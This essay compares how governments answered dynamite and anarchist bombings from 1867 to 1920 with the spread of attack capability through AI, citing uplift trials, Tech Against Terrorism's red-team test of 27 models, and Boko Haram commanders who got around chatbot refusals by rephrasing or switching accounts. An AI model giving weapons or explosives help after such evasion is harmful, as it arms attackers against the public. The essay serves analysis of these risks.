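# State responses to democratized destructive technology, from dynamite to advanced AI

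## Dynamite and anarchist violence, 1867 to 1920

Democratized destructive capability means that individuals or small groups can do harm on a scale once limited to states. Dynamite is the best-known early example. Alfred Nobel, a Swedish chemist and manufacturer, patented it in 1867 for use in mines and tunnels, and by the early 1880s Irish nationalists were using it against public buildings in London. Anarchists soon took it up too. Over the next four decades, anarchists with bombs, knives and pistols killed a president of France, a king of Italy, a president of the United States and a few hundred other people outside Russia.

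Governments responded with laws on explosives and speech, political police, deportations and international agreements. They may face a similar problem again if artificial intelligence gives people the means to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks they could not have managed alone.

### A safer explosive

Before dynamite, the strongest explosive in industrial use was nitroglycerine, an oily liquid that the Italian chemist Ascanio Sobrero discovered in 1847. Sobrero warned that nobody could handle it safely, but Alfred Nobel worked with it anyway. *Alfred Nobel* (Frängsmyr, 1996) reports that an explosion at the family's Stockholm factory in September 1864 killed Nobel's brother Emil and four other people. In April 1866, freight inspectors in San Francisco opened a leaking, unlabelled crate of nitroglycerine, and the blast killed 15. California banned transport of the substance in the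 state. After further accidents in Panama and Sydney, several countries banned it altogether, according to *Dynamite* (Stubblefield, 2026), a University of Michigan case study.

Nobel's solution was to absorb liquid nitroglycerine in a porous earth. The paste was somewhat weaker than the pure liquid, but workers could shape it and carry it over rough roads, and it needed a blasting cap to set it off. Nobel patented it in Britain, Sweden and the United States in 1867. Demand grew quickly as railways, ports and mines expanded.

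The historian Paul Avrich described dynamite as "the poor man's natural weapon". The qualities that made it useful to tunnel builders also made it useful to bombers. One person could carry a powerful charge through a city with much less risk of dying on the way. Dynamite was also easy to buy. As late as 1903, Stubblefield notes, the manager of a New York dynamite company complained to the press that anyone could buy a case with no questions asked, and called for a law to stop it.

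Some statistical evidence supports the idea that bombers used whatever explosives were on sale nearby. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin compiled a database of bombings for her book *Power to the People*. Hammes (2020), reviewing the book in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, reports that the great majority of 1,291 bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Stiles (2023), in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*, gives the distance as 200 miles for Europe. Both distances are large, and factories probably also stood near industrial districts, where strikes and radical groups were common, so the pattern alone does not show that supply drove the attacks.

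A few people could cause carnage in a street before dynamite existed. In January 1858, nine years before Nobel patented dynamite, the Italian revolutionary Felice Orsini tried to kill Napoleon III in Paris with bombs that killed eight people and injured 142. Dynamite made such attacks easier to prepare and possible for many more people. Contemporaries saw it as a bigger change than that. In the introduction to *The Battle against Anarchist Terrorism*, the historian Richard Bach Jensen (2014) compares their reaction to the later reaction to the atomic bomb.

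### Propaganda by the deed

Anarchism is a political movement that seeks a free society without a state. Most anarchists spent their time on newspapers, unions and experiments in communal living. The movement became linked with dynamite through propaganda by the deed, the belief that violent acts such as bombings and assassinations would inspire revolt. Bantman (2019), in *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed*, writes that only a minority of anarchists held this belief, even at the height of the attacks. Kassel (2009), in *Terrorism and the International Anarchist Movement*, likewise distinguishes the movement's main theorists, many of whom disapproved of violence or had mixed views of it, from the poor and isolated people who often carried it out.

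The "deed" in "propaganda of the deed" was at first an insurrection intended to teach peasants by example, not an assassination. The Neapolitan revolutionary Carlo Pisacane wrote in 1857 that ideas come from deeds, not the other way round, and then landed in southern Italy with a small band to start a rising. The local people did not join, and villagers killed him. Twenty years later, the anarchists Errico Malatesta and Carlo Cafiero led another failed rising, near Benevento.

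In December 1880 Cafiero wrote in the Geneva paper *Le Révolté* of permanent revolt by "the spoken and written word, the sword, dynamite". Peter Kropotkin, the Russian anarchist who edited the paper, disliked both this definition and the phrase "propaganda by the deed", though he too grew more radical around this time. Later writers have sometimes credited him with Cafiero's words. The movement had repeatedly failed to draw crowds to its uprisings. In July 1881, as Whelehan recounts in *The Dynamiters*, Cafiero declared the old school of mass insurrection impotent and recommended tiny groups with dynamite instead.

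That same month about 45 delegates met in London for an International Social Revolutionary Congress. Russian revolutionaries had killed Tsar Alexander II four months earlier, and the delegates talked of little else. They resolved to use propaganda by the deed as well as spoken and written propaganda, and recommended the study of "technical and chemical sciences". They also founded an international organisation, which became known as the Black International. Its only central body was an information bureau, which soon lapsed. One participant was an agent provocateur of the French police, meaning a police agent who encourages or organises the crime he is meant to prevent.

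Two other movements used bombs in these years, and contemporaries often confused them with the anarchists. The Fenians were Irish nationalists who wanted an independent republic. A faction in the United States took up bombing because it believed insurrection hurt the Irish more than the authorities, while explosions in Britain would disrupt the British economy and spare Ireland. The Russian populists of the People's Will wanted to force constitutional change on the tsarist state. Unlike the anarchists, who wanted no government, both groups wanted a different one.

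### The attacks

The Fenian dynamite campaign ran from 1881 to 1885. A bomb on the London Underground injured 70 people in 1883. The next year an explosion damaged Scotland Yard and destroyed some of the police records on the Fenians. On a Saturday afternoon in January 1885, three bombs went off at almost the same time in the House of Commons, Westminster Hall and the Tower of London. The Commons chamber was empty and few people were hurt. Whelehan notes that many of the campaign's other devices failed to explode.

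The People's Will was deadlier. After a failed attempt in 1879, its members killed Alexander II in March 1881 with homemade bombs. The throwers had to stand so close that they could hardly expect to survive.

Chicago's Haymarket bombing of May 1886 was the first notorious anarchist case in the United States. Someone threw a bomb at police during a public meeting, and the police opened fire after the explosion. Seven officers and four civilians died, and police gunfire killed some, perhaps all, of the civilians. A court convicted eight anarchists without establishing who had thrown the bomb. The state hanged four of them, and anarchists around the world came to honour them as martyrs.

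The Paris attacks of 1892 to 1894 were largely a chain of reprisals (Tiso 2017, *Dynamite for the people*). Police had abused three anarchist prisoners at Clichy after the May Day demonstrations of 1891. In 1892 a man who called himself Ravachol, already a robber and murderer, bombed the homes of two members of the judiciary, killing no one. He was guillotined after a waiter recognised him. That November Émile Henry left a bomb outside the offices of a mining company that had just broken a strike. Police carried it to their station, where it killed five of them. In December 1893 Auguste Vaillant threw a bomb into the Chamber of Deputies. It killed no one, and the speaker let the session continue, but the state executed Vaillant. Henry responded in February 1894 by bombing the Café Terminus, killing one customer and injuring twenty. He told his jury that the whole bourgeoisie lived by exploitation,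 so none of them could be innocent victims. On 24 June 1894 an Italian baker, Sante Caserio, fatally stabbed President Sadi Carnot, who had refused to spare Vaillant.

The bombings in Barcelona were worse than those in Paris. In November 1893 Santiago Salvador bombed the audience at the Liceu opera house, killing about twenty people, apparently to avenge an anarchist executed for trying to kill an army officer. In June 1896 a bomb at a Corpus Christi procession killed eight more. The Spanish government arrested and tortured anarchists, including innocent ones. In London one of the torture victims showed his scars to an Italian exile, Michele Angiolillo, who travelled to Spain and shot the prime minister, Antonio Cánovas del Castillo, in August 1897.

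Three more killings followed. Luigi Lucheni stabbed Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Geneva in September 1898, which prompted an international conference in Rome. In July 1900 Gaetano Bresci, a silk weaver from Paterson, New Jersey, shot King Umberto I of Italy, who had decorated the general responsible for shooting protesters in Milan. Leon Czolgosz shot President William McKinley in September 1901.

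By then attacks were becoming less frequent in Europe, except in Spain and Russia, but the worst American attacks were still to come. At the end of April 1919 someone mailed thirty bombs to prominent officials, including the attorney general and mayors. On 2 June bombs went off almost simultaneously at officials' homes in seven cities. Historians attribute this campaign to followers of Luigi Galleani, an Italian anarchist who had advocated violence while living in the United States. On 16 September 1920 a large dynamite bomb exploded in Wall Street. Several historians suspect Mario Buda, a member of Galleani's circle.

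### Counting the dead

Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, calculated that anarchist bombs, guns and daggers killed at least 160 people and injured about 500 outside the Russian Empire between 1880 and 1914. That is fewer than five deaths a year. The figures are Jensen's own compilation. Jensen (2015), in *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914*, gives a higher count of more than 220 dead and over 750 injured. The later count starts two years earlier and includes "real or alleged" anarchist attacks, so part of the increase may come from doubtful cases.

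The rank of some victims shocked people more than the total number. According to Jensen, anarchists or former anarchists killed seven monarchs and heads of state or government from 1894 to 1912, more than any other terrorist group has. The seven are the five victims from Carnot to McKinley (though Elisabeth was a ruler's wife), the Russian prime minister Pyotr Stolypin in 1911, and the Spanish prime minister José Canalejas in 1912.

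Violence in Russia differed in scale and in kind. Anarchist terrorism hardly existed there before the revolution of 1905. State authority then partly collapsed, and political killings reached about 4,000 in 1906 and 1907. The historian Anna Geifman attributes at least half of these to anarchists, along with most of the roughly 17,000 people whom terrorists killed or wounded between 1901 and 1916. Jensen repeats these estimates conditionally, and in a later article he says only that the toll including Russia may exceed 1,000 dead, well below what Geifman's numbers imply. Precise numbers are impossible because anarchists, Socialist Revolutionaries and robbers were all killing people in something close to civil war. For the same reason, the Russian numbers are poor evidence of what lone bombers could do against a working state.

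Anarchist explosives killed 52 to 62 people in the United States between July 1914 and September 1920, including eight anarchists whose own bombs went off early. More than half died in the Wall Street bombing, for which sources give different tolls. Jensen reports 33 dead and over 200 injured, Hammes 30 dead and over 300 wounded, Bantman and Tiso 38 dead, and Stiles 40 dead. None of them explains the figure. The counts probably differ because the lower ones stop on or soon after the day of the explosion, while the higher ones include people who died later of their wounds.

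Counts of bombings are even less reliable than counts of deaths. Hammes reports that Cronin's research found 216 bombings by anarchists and unionists in the whole United States between 1867 and 1934. Stubblefield repeats a claim that New York City alone had 7,000 bombings over thirty years, most of them political. The two figures cannot be counts of the same thing, so the larger one must either be wrong or include a great deal of ordinary crime.

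Any total also depends on who counts as an anarchist, and newspapers and officials used the word for almost anyone who threw a bomb. After an explosion killed two Britons in Bengal in April 1908, *The Times* quoted a senior policeman who blamed the example of anarchists in Europe and America. The Indian nationalists whom the British press called anarchists wanted a nation-state of their own and disputed the label. Many people blamed anarchists, probably wrongly, for the murders of the Bulgarian prime minister Dimitar Petkov in 1907 and of the king and crown prince of Portugal in 1908. Later writers still use the word loosely. Stubblefield calls the People's Will an anarchist group, and Tiso lists Alexander II among the anarchists' victims.

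### Daggers and pistols

Dynamite killed none of the seven rulers on Jensen's list. Caserio used a dagger, Lucheni used a sharpened file, and the other five assassins used handguns. Jensen concludes more generally that blades and pistols worked better for assassination, while bombs were more dangerous to bystanders. In Madrid in 1906, a bomb meant for King Alfonso XIII of Spain missed him and killed twenty-three other people. The intended victim of the Wall Street bombing may have been the banker J. P. Morgan, who was in Scotland at the time, and most of the dead were junior employees.

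The attacks that most alarmed governments needed no new technology. Dynamite added indiscriminate attacks on theatres, cafés and processions, but even these had erratic results: bombs killed twenty people at the Liceu, one at the Café Terminus and none in the Chamber of Deputies.

### The feared conspiracy

With one or two important exceptions, Jensen finds, the anarchist attacks had no link to a conspiracy of any size, and none belonged to a plan to wipe out the world's rulers. Many contemporaries believed that a single organisation was behind them. The London congress had announced one, and the quick succession of bombings in France, Spain and Italy between 1892 and 1894 looked coordinated. But investigators never found substantial evidence of a plot behind Carnot's murder, and Bresci said he had left every political association six months before sailing for Italy, to be freer. The Italian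 government long remained obsessed with Malatesta, although he had publicly renounced propaganda by the deed in the early 1890s and historians cannot tie him directly to any violent act after the 1870s. The Galleanist bombings of 1919 were the clearest exception, since setting off explosions in seven cities on one night required organisation.

Newspapers did much to create the impression of a single wave of anarchist violence sweeping the world. They linked events that had little to do with one another, including some that had nothing to do with anarchism. The new illustrated press had a commercial reason to do this, and in some cases a political one, since the scare also discredited ordinary labour movements. In April 1892, *Le Petit Journal* of Paris, which claimed five million readers by 1899, gave its full colour page to Ravachol's arrest and drew him as a giant wrestling with policemen.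 Tiso thinks that such pictures helped to make him a folk hero. Anarchists also read the papers, and some came to believe they had the power that journalists ascribed to them. Hammes describes a loop in which successful bombings drew people to anarchism, which led to more bombings. That may hold for the early 1890s, but from the middle of the decade most anarchists rejected such attacks, partly because the violence was driving away the workers they hoped to win.

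Patchy records suggest that Italian emigrants involved in anarchist terrorism had more often become radicals before leaving Italy than afterward. The Italian press claimed that schools of anarchism abroad corrupted innocent emigrants. Jensen checked this claim against the biographies of 27 Italian anarchists involved in terrorist acts between 1881 and 1914. Fifteen had lived abroad before taking part, but only three or four had become anarchists after leaving Italy.

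Crossland's *No one is safe* describes the attackers of the 1890s as self-radicalised men who were hard for the authorities to deal with because they needed no conspiracy. Police could place an informer in a secret society, but that did not help against a man who read the papers, bought a knife and told nobody. Jensen attributes much of the era's fear to this kind of attacker, whom no one could identify in advance. Many European governments admitted in private that they hesitated to publicly oppose the anarchists for fear of provoking an attack on their own leaders.

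## How far AI is spreading destructive capability

A lone attacker in the 1890s could buy dynamite in a shop, but he still had to build a working bomb, and many bombers failed. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, supply expertise, not materials. They can help when something goes wrong and write working software. How closely AI resembles dynamite therefore depends on how much a lack of expertise, rather than of materials or willing people, has limited violence.

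### Which technologies violent groups adopt

Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, distinguishes open technological revolutions from closed ones. Nuclear weapons came from a closed revolution, in which governments paid for the research, kept it secret and limited access to people with clearances. In an open revolution, companies sell the technology to anyone, and buyers find uses that the inventor never planned. Cronin sees the late nineteenth century as the last open period before the present one. The public could then buy wiring kits, chemicals and explosives at a hardware store or through the mail, and dynamite sold in Oregon for 36 cents a pound.

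Cronin's book *Power to the People* (2019) examines which of these openly sold technologies end up with violent groups, with dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle as its main historical cases. According to Hammes, Cronin finds that such groups want weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and effective. It helps if the technology has many uses, combines well with other new inventions and has symbolic force. The American Physical Society (APS), in its review, quotes a version of the list that adds that the technology is almost by definition off the shelf and no longer at the cutting edge. Dynamite fits this description well, since it had been on the market for fourteen years when the Fenians began their campaign in 1881.

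The list works better as a description than as a forecast. Nobody has tested it against the many cheap, portable technologies that violent groups ignored, and the APS review criticizes Cronin for not making a strong case that terrorists can carry out the new kinds of attack the book warns about. Chatbots fit the list in being cheap, simple and versatile, but their effectiveness is disputed. The list's point about the cutting edge also implies that violent groups will mostly use ordinary models that have been around for a while.

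AI also falls partly into each of Cronin's two categories. Usually only large firms and states can afford the computing power to build a leading model (Fishman 2026, *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*), but almost anyone can use one.

### Dynamite and AI compared

Any comparison has to treat hosted and open-weight AI models separately. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can copy, run and alter it. Fishman notes that open models are less powerful than the best hosted ones, but can run on fairly simple devices and are not subject to the security practices of the big AI companies.

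| Property | Dynamite, around 1890 | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Cents per pound | Free, or a modest subscription | Free to download, but the user needs a computer that can run it |
| Skill needed | Enough to build a bomb that goes off | Little to ask a question, more to spot a wrong answer | The same, plus some technical skill to set it up |
| Physical bottleneck | Fresh explosive for every bomb, carried to the target | Almost none for a cyberattack; materials, equipment and practice for a physical weapon | As for a hosted model |
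| Ease of copying | None; each charge explodes once | Users cannot copy the model | Unlimited |
| Traceability | A seller might remember a buyer | The provider can log accounts and requests | No provider records if the model runs offline |
| Can the supplier see and stop misuse? | Not after the sale | Yes, imperfectly | Not once copies are in circulation |
| Do defenders gain as much as attackers? | Hardly at all | Perhaps in computer security, less so in biology | As for a hosted model |

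AI helps would-be attackers with skill more than materials, roughly the reverse of what dynamite did. Such people have always looked for instruction, and Levenson's *Ideology Alone is Not Enough* traces their search from nineteenth-century pamphlets and public lectures on dynamite to the printed manuals of the twentieth century. The manuals often contained errors or emphasized ideology over accuracy, so readers had to fill the gaps themselves. Levenson expects AI to help fill them, mostly by answering questions that look harmless individually. But successful attackers have usually combined several ways of learning, and Levenson doubts that any simulation will replace practice with real materials.

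The clearest difference between dynamite and AI models is that models can be copied. A gang that used up its stolen dynamite had to steal more, and police who seized explosives reduced the supply. Seizing a laptop with an open-weight model on it does not affect the other copies. A government can restrict future releases, but it cannot recall a model that has already been published. Free tools can strip the safety controls from published models, according to *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), a statement from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet.

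AI providers can watch the users of hosted models much more closely than a dynamite company could watch its customers. They can refuse a request, keep a record of it and close the account. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, writes that the company uses a separate system to detect and block answers about biological weapons. He puts its cost at close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Nothing obliges other companies to pay for the same protection, and Amodei worries that competition will push them to drop it. A determined user can also fool the system or go to a less careful provider.

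AI gives defenders the same tools as attackers, whereas dynamite was of almost no use to the police who hunted bombers. How much AI helps defenders varies by field. In computer security, a defender can use a model to look for the same weaknesses an attacker would. In biology, Amodei expects attackers to keep the advantage for now, because a contagious agent spreads by itself, while detection, vaccines and treatment have to reach large numbers of people quickly.

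### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

Amodei argues that people able to release a plague today have little reason to do it, because they probably have a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined temperament. An angry loner might want to release one but lacks the training. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner an expert's abilities.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs, had tens of thousands of followers, took in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations and recruited scientists. It made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it on the crowded Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The attack killed 13 people, or 14 by Amodei's count, and injured hundreds more. It killed fewer people than one man had killed with bombs a century earlier at the Liceu opera house in Barcelona, where about twenty died.

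Other groups did no better with unconventional weapons. At its height, the Islamic State ruled more people than live in New York City and taxed them to fund an army of about 30,000, yet its chemical weapons never got beyond crude chlorine devices and weak mustard gas. Individual expertise did not guarantee a high death toll either. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a leading American biological weapons researcher, acted alone in sending the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. By contrast, a man with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016 with semi-automatic weapons.

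Aum had its own scientists, so a chatbot that answers like a scientist would have helped it less than it would help a group with none. Aum still failed to kill on a large scale, which is a reason to doubt that expert advice is enough. Amodei would answer that book knowledge is the easy part. He worries about a model that guides an ordinary person for weeks or months and helps correct each mistake, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer. Aum's history does not show whether that kind of help would work, but an experiment can test part of the question.

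### AI help in the laboratory

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much an AI system adds to a person's ability to cause harm, compared with the tools they had before. A researcher quoted by the German broadcaster DW asks whether the system provides information that a person could not otherwise get, and whether that makes a real difference. Most public studies have tested uplift on paper, by asking people to find information or write a plan.

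*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and the other 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants got safety training but no scientific instructions, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

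Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, so AI made no significant difference to the main result.

But with so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates it observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The margin of error on the main result includes anything from a 75% reduction in the success rate with AI to a 2.6-fold increase.

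Other measures tended to favour the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The team also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the team ran a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI gave about a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

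Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Among those with AI, people who used it more did no better at growing cells.

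The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks that participants did not have to combine. But it probably understates what AI can do now. The models date from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues also point to newer systems built for biology that make fewer of the errors that hampered the DNA task, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

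Anthropic's estimate for the same period was higher. According to Amodei, its measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The company therefore released Claude Opus 4 and its successors under stricter safeguards. Amodei believed models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

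The two estimates are closer than they look. Hong and colleagues could not rule out a doubling for a typical task, and a tripling lies just outside their estimated range. But succeeding at separate tasks is far from completing the whole process, and the trial gives no direct evidence about the whole process. It did show that strong scores on written biology tests can greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner with lab work.

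### Cyberattack

AI comes closest to being a weapon in itself in cyberattacks, which need no laboratory. A model that can find a flaw in a program and write the code to exploit it has done most of the attacker's work. Amodei notes that, unlike AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, some at large scale and for state espionage. He still considers them less serious than biological attacks because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

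Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar forecast for the years to 2027. It judged that AI would matter most by helping people find software flaws and write code to exploit them. It expected most groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models to improve their abilities, and thought capable open-source models would make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence.

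States remain the main threat to the most important targets. The NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026, and it believed that about 75% had links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. These figures don't measure ordinary crime against businesses and individuals, but they are evidence against the idea that small groups have already caught up with governments in cyberattacks. In 2009 President Barack Obama warned that al-Qaeda might use a few keystrokes as a weapon of mass disruption, but by the spring of 2026 nobody had confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

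### Chatbots in the hands of armed groups

Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses to 27 leading models and published the results in July 2026. The models fully refused 57% of the time. About a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Two open models with their safety controls removed complied with nearly everything. The group regards its figures as a minimum because the test used single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of use the group has identified.

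That may be right about how often models give such answers, but the biology trial shows how much can go wrong between getting a usable answer and carrying out an attack. The group also keeps a list of over 30 publicly known cases in which people got practical help from AI with terrorism or other mass violence. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths, though this does not show that the victims would have lived without the AI's help.

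The most detailed evidence about an active armed group comes from northeast Nigeria, where the researcher Antonia Juelich studied Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency with two rival factions, through 57 interviews with 27 former members. HSToday's summary of the study, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, reports that both factions used well-known chatbots to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons, improve explosives, and plan and review operations. Former members of the faction aligned with the Islamic State said that foreign operatives brought laptops and trained commanders between 2023 and 2025. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users generally got around the refusal or switched accounts.

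One former fighter recalled that the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. Others spoke of more powerful explosives. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities and does not claim that it enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. The men were also speaking from memory and may have credited AI with gains that came from the foreign trainers or from experience.

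Few individuals in these camps gained any power of their own. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots. They passed questions to commanders or special AI units, who put them to the models and sent back the answers. AI strengthened an organisation that already had weapons, fighters and a chain of command, which is quite different from empowering the lone attacker in Amodei's argument. But the case also shows that providers have limited power to cut people off. Most of the chatbots were hosted services, yet trained users with several accounts kept using them.

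### How much the barriers have fallen

Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has restrained mass-casualty attackers more than a lack of motive, and that AI is making up for the missing capability. The claim about capability fits the dynamite era poorly. Dynamite was cheap and easy to buy, yet anarchists outside Russia killed fewer than five people a year on average. Rifles and trucks are easy to get today, and very few people use them for murder. The claim fits Aum and the Islamic State much better, because both wanted to do far more damage with unconventional weapons than they managed.

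Those who think the barriers are coming down accept that terrorists have a poor record with such weapons, but doubt that this record is still a good guide. Violent movements have often attracted educated people, especially engineers, who could use new tools. Software can now design things that once took a specialist laboratory years. In August 2026, Stanford University scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them dangerous to people. Making such viruses still takes a specialist laboratory and considerable skill, so the announcement is better evidence of where the science is heading than of what a terrorist could do now.

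Sceptics point out that terrorists have been quick to adopt new means of communication, such as newspapers, television and livestreaming, but prefer cheap, familiar and reliable methods for attacks. The Provisional IRA used a pocket timer made to remind motorists about parking meters, and many recent attackers have used knives or vehicles. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026, accordingly predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with terrorists relying on commercial and open-source tools.

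The Nigerian interviews weaken one part of the sceptical case, the belief that terrorists use AI mainly for propaganda. They support another part, because the fighters used AI to improve the guns, bombs and raids they already relied on. Fishman, who discloses that he co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI firms, expects this pattern to continue. He thinks AI will help small groups mainly by making less skilled people competent, for instance at attacking from a distance with drones that run open models. Such drones might often pick the wrong target, which an army would find unacceptable but a group willing to kill bystanders might tolerate.

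On the evidence so far, AI has made some existing kinds of attack easier, but nobody has shown that it can give a small group a weapon capable of killing thousands. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to treat an unlikely but enormous danger. Amodei concedes that biological weapons may not appeal to most violent people, because they can infect the attacker, are hard to aim, and require months of patient, careful work. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as many people become able to carry one out. But he considers the risk serious over several years with millions of potential users, since only one of them needs to have the motive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his "vulnerable world hypothesis" on the same kind of case.

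Money and attention spent guarding against such a danger can't be spent on attacks with knives and trucks or on hostile states. Frightened governments can also make large mistakes. The fear that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons of mass destruction to terrorists was one of the main arguments for invading Iraq in 2003. He had no such weapons, and the invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians.

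## Controlling access to explosives, AI models and DNA synthesis

Access control means rules on who may obtain a dangerous material, tool or service. Governments that applied it to dynamite focused on the places most of the explosive had to pass through, such as factories, storehouses and shops. They licensed the people who worked there and made them keep records. They also made it a crime to possess explosives without a good explanation, so that police could arrest people before a bomb went off. Companies and governments now use parts of this system for AI models, advanced computer chips and DNA that laboratories order from commercial suppliers.

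### Britain's two explosives acts

Britain already licensed explosives when the Fenians began bombing London. The *Explosives Act 1875* restricted manufacture to licensed factories and storage to approved premises, with exceptions for private use and small chemical experiments. The act was meant to prevent accidents, and Sir Richard Cross, home secretary when it passed, later said it had saved many lives in gunpowder factories.

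The exceptions were generous. Any private person could keep 15 pounds of dynamite, and local authorities had to register anyone who applied to keep 60 pounds. In 1883 the home secretary, Sir William Harcourt, told the Commons that ten people in a lodging house could legally hold 150 pounds between them (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*). Police in Birmingham had just arrested a man for making nitroglycerine, and Harcourt said that if they released him, he could demand registration like anyone else.

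Harcourt gave notice of a new bill on Friday 6 April 1883. On Monday the Commons took it through every stage without a vote against it. The Lords received it that evening, suspended their standing orders and, according to Hansard, passed it before adjourning at half past eleven. The *Explosive Substances Act 1883* is dated the next day. The Spectator's *The Dynamite Bill* defended the haste by comparing Parliament to people on a burning ship, who had to obey the officers or face disaster.

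Under the act, causing a dangerous explosion carried up to life in prison, even if it hurt nobody. Attempting or plotting one, or possessing explosives for that purpose, carried up to 20 years. Possession with criminal intent had previously carried two years. Magistrates could question witnesses under oath before police had charged anyone. Witnesses had to answer even if they incriminated themselves, but prosecutors could not use those answers against them. Harcourt said a similar power in Ireland had led police to the men who murdered two senior officials in Phoenix Park, Dublin, in 1882.

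Lord Salisbury, who led the Conservative opposition in the Lords, accepted that there was an emergency but called the bill panic legislation. He would have agreed to a temporary act but objected to permanently changing basic rules of criminal law in one night. He also disliked the definition of explosives, which included their ingredients and so covered alcohol, sawdust, cotton waste and a chemical that photographers used. The Lord Chancellor replied that the law should be permanent because explosives would remain easy to make, move and misuse even if the Fenian conspiracy ended.

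### Suspicious possession

The most contested clause, section 4, made it a crime to make or possess explosives in suspicious circumstances, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The prosecution must show reasonable grounds to suspect that the accused had no lawful purpose, and the accused must then show that he had one. According to *Explosives and explosive substances defined*, a guide from the law firm Olliers, he must prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. In most criminal cases, the prosecution must instead prove a guilty purpose beyond reasonable doubt.

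Harcourt's precedent was an 1861 law on people found at night with housebreaking tools. He argued that if a man had to explain why he was carrying a picklock, he should also have to explain a hundredweight of nitroglycerine. One MP asked whether a suspected poacher could go to prison over an ounce of gunpowder. Ministers answered that any prosecution would need the Attorney General's consent. Defendants could also give evidence for themselves, which ordinary criminal law did not yet allow. Cross supported the bill but would have preferred a two-year limit on this clause.

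Courts have since had to decide what counts as a lawful purpose. The UK Supreme Court's *R v Copeland* (2020) describes a 1971 Northern Irish case in which a Catholic man in a Protestant district bought a pistol after threats of violence. An appeal court overturned his section 4 conviction because the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury that self-defence could be a lawful purpose.

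Chez Copeland was a 22-year-old autistic man with no criminal record who had bought chemicals online and made a few grams of a sensitive explosive. In 2018, police found it in his bedroom and garden shed. He said a film about bomb disposal had made him want to understand explosives. The lower courts ruled that this could not be a defence. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that private experiment and self-education could be lawful purposes, though Olliers notes that the defence fails if the person knowingly or recklessly endangers others.

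Section 4 of the Explosive Substances Act 1883 is still in force, and its maximum sentence is now life imprisonment. It lets police intervene early, but it can put a person who meant no harm at risk of a very long sentence. Most of the licensing sections of the Explosives Act 1875 have been repealed, and the Explosives Regulations 2014 now cover licensing. The 1875 act's ban on selling gunpowder in the street remains, with a maximum fine of £2.

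### Permits for buyers

A few weeks after Section 4, which didn't determine who could buy dynamite, the government addressed that question through an Order in Council, a form of executive decree. Anyone who wanted to keep dynamite or similar explosives needed a free certificate from the police or magistrates stating that he was a proper person to have them. In May 1883 an MP asked whether criminals had bought dynamite from dealers. According to Hansard, Harcourt replied that the fault of the existing law was that nobody knew how people came to possess it. He hoped the certificates would produce a register.

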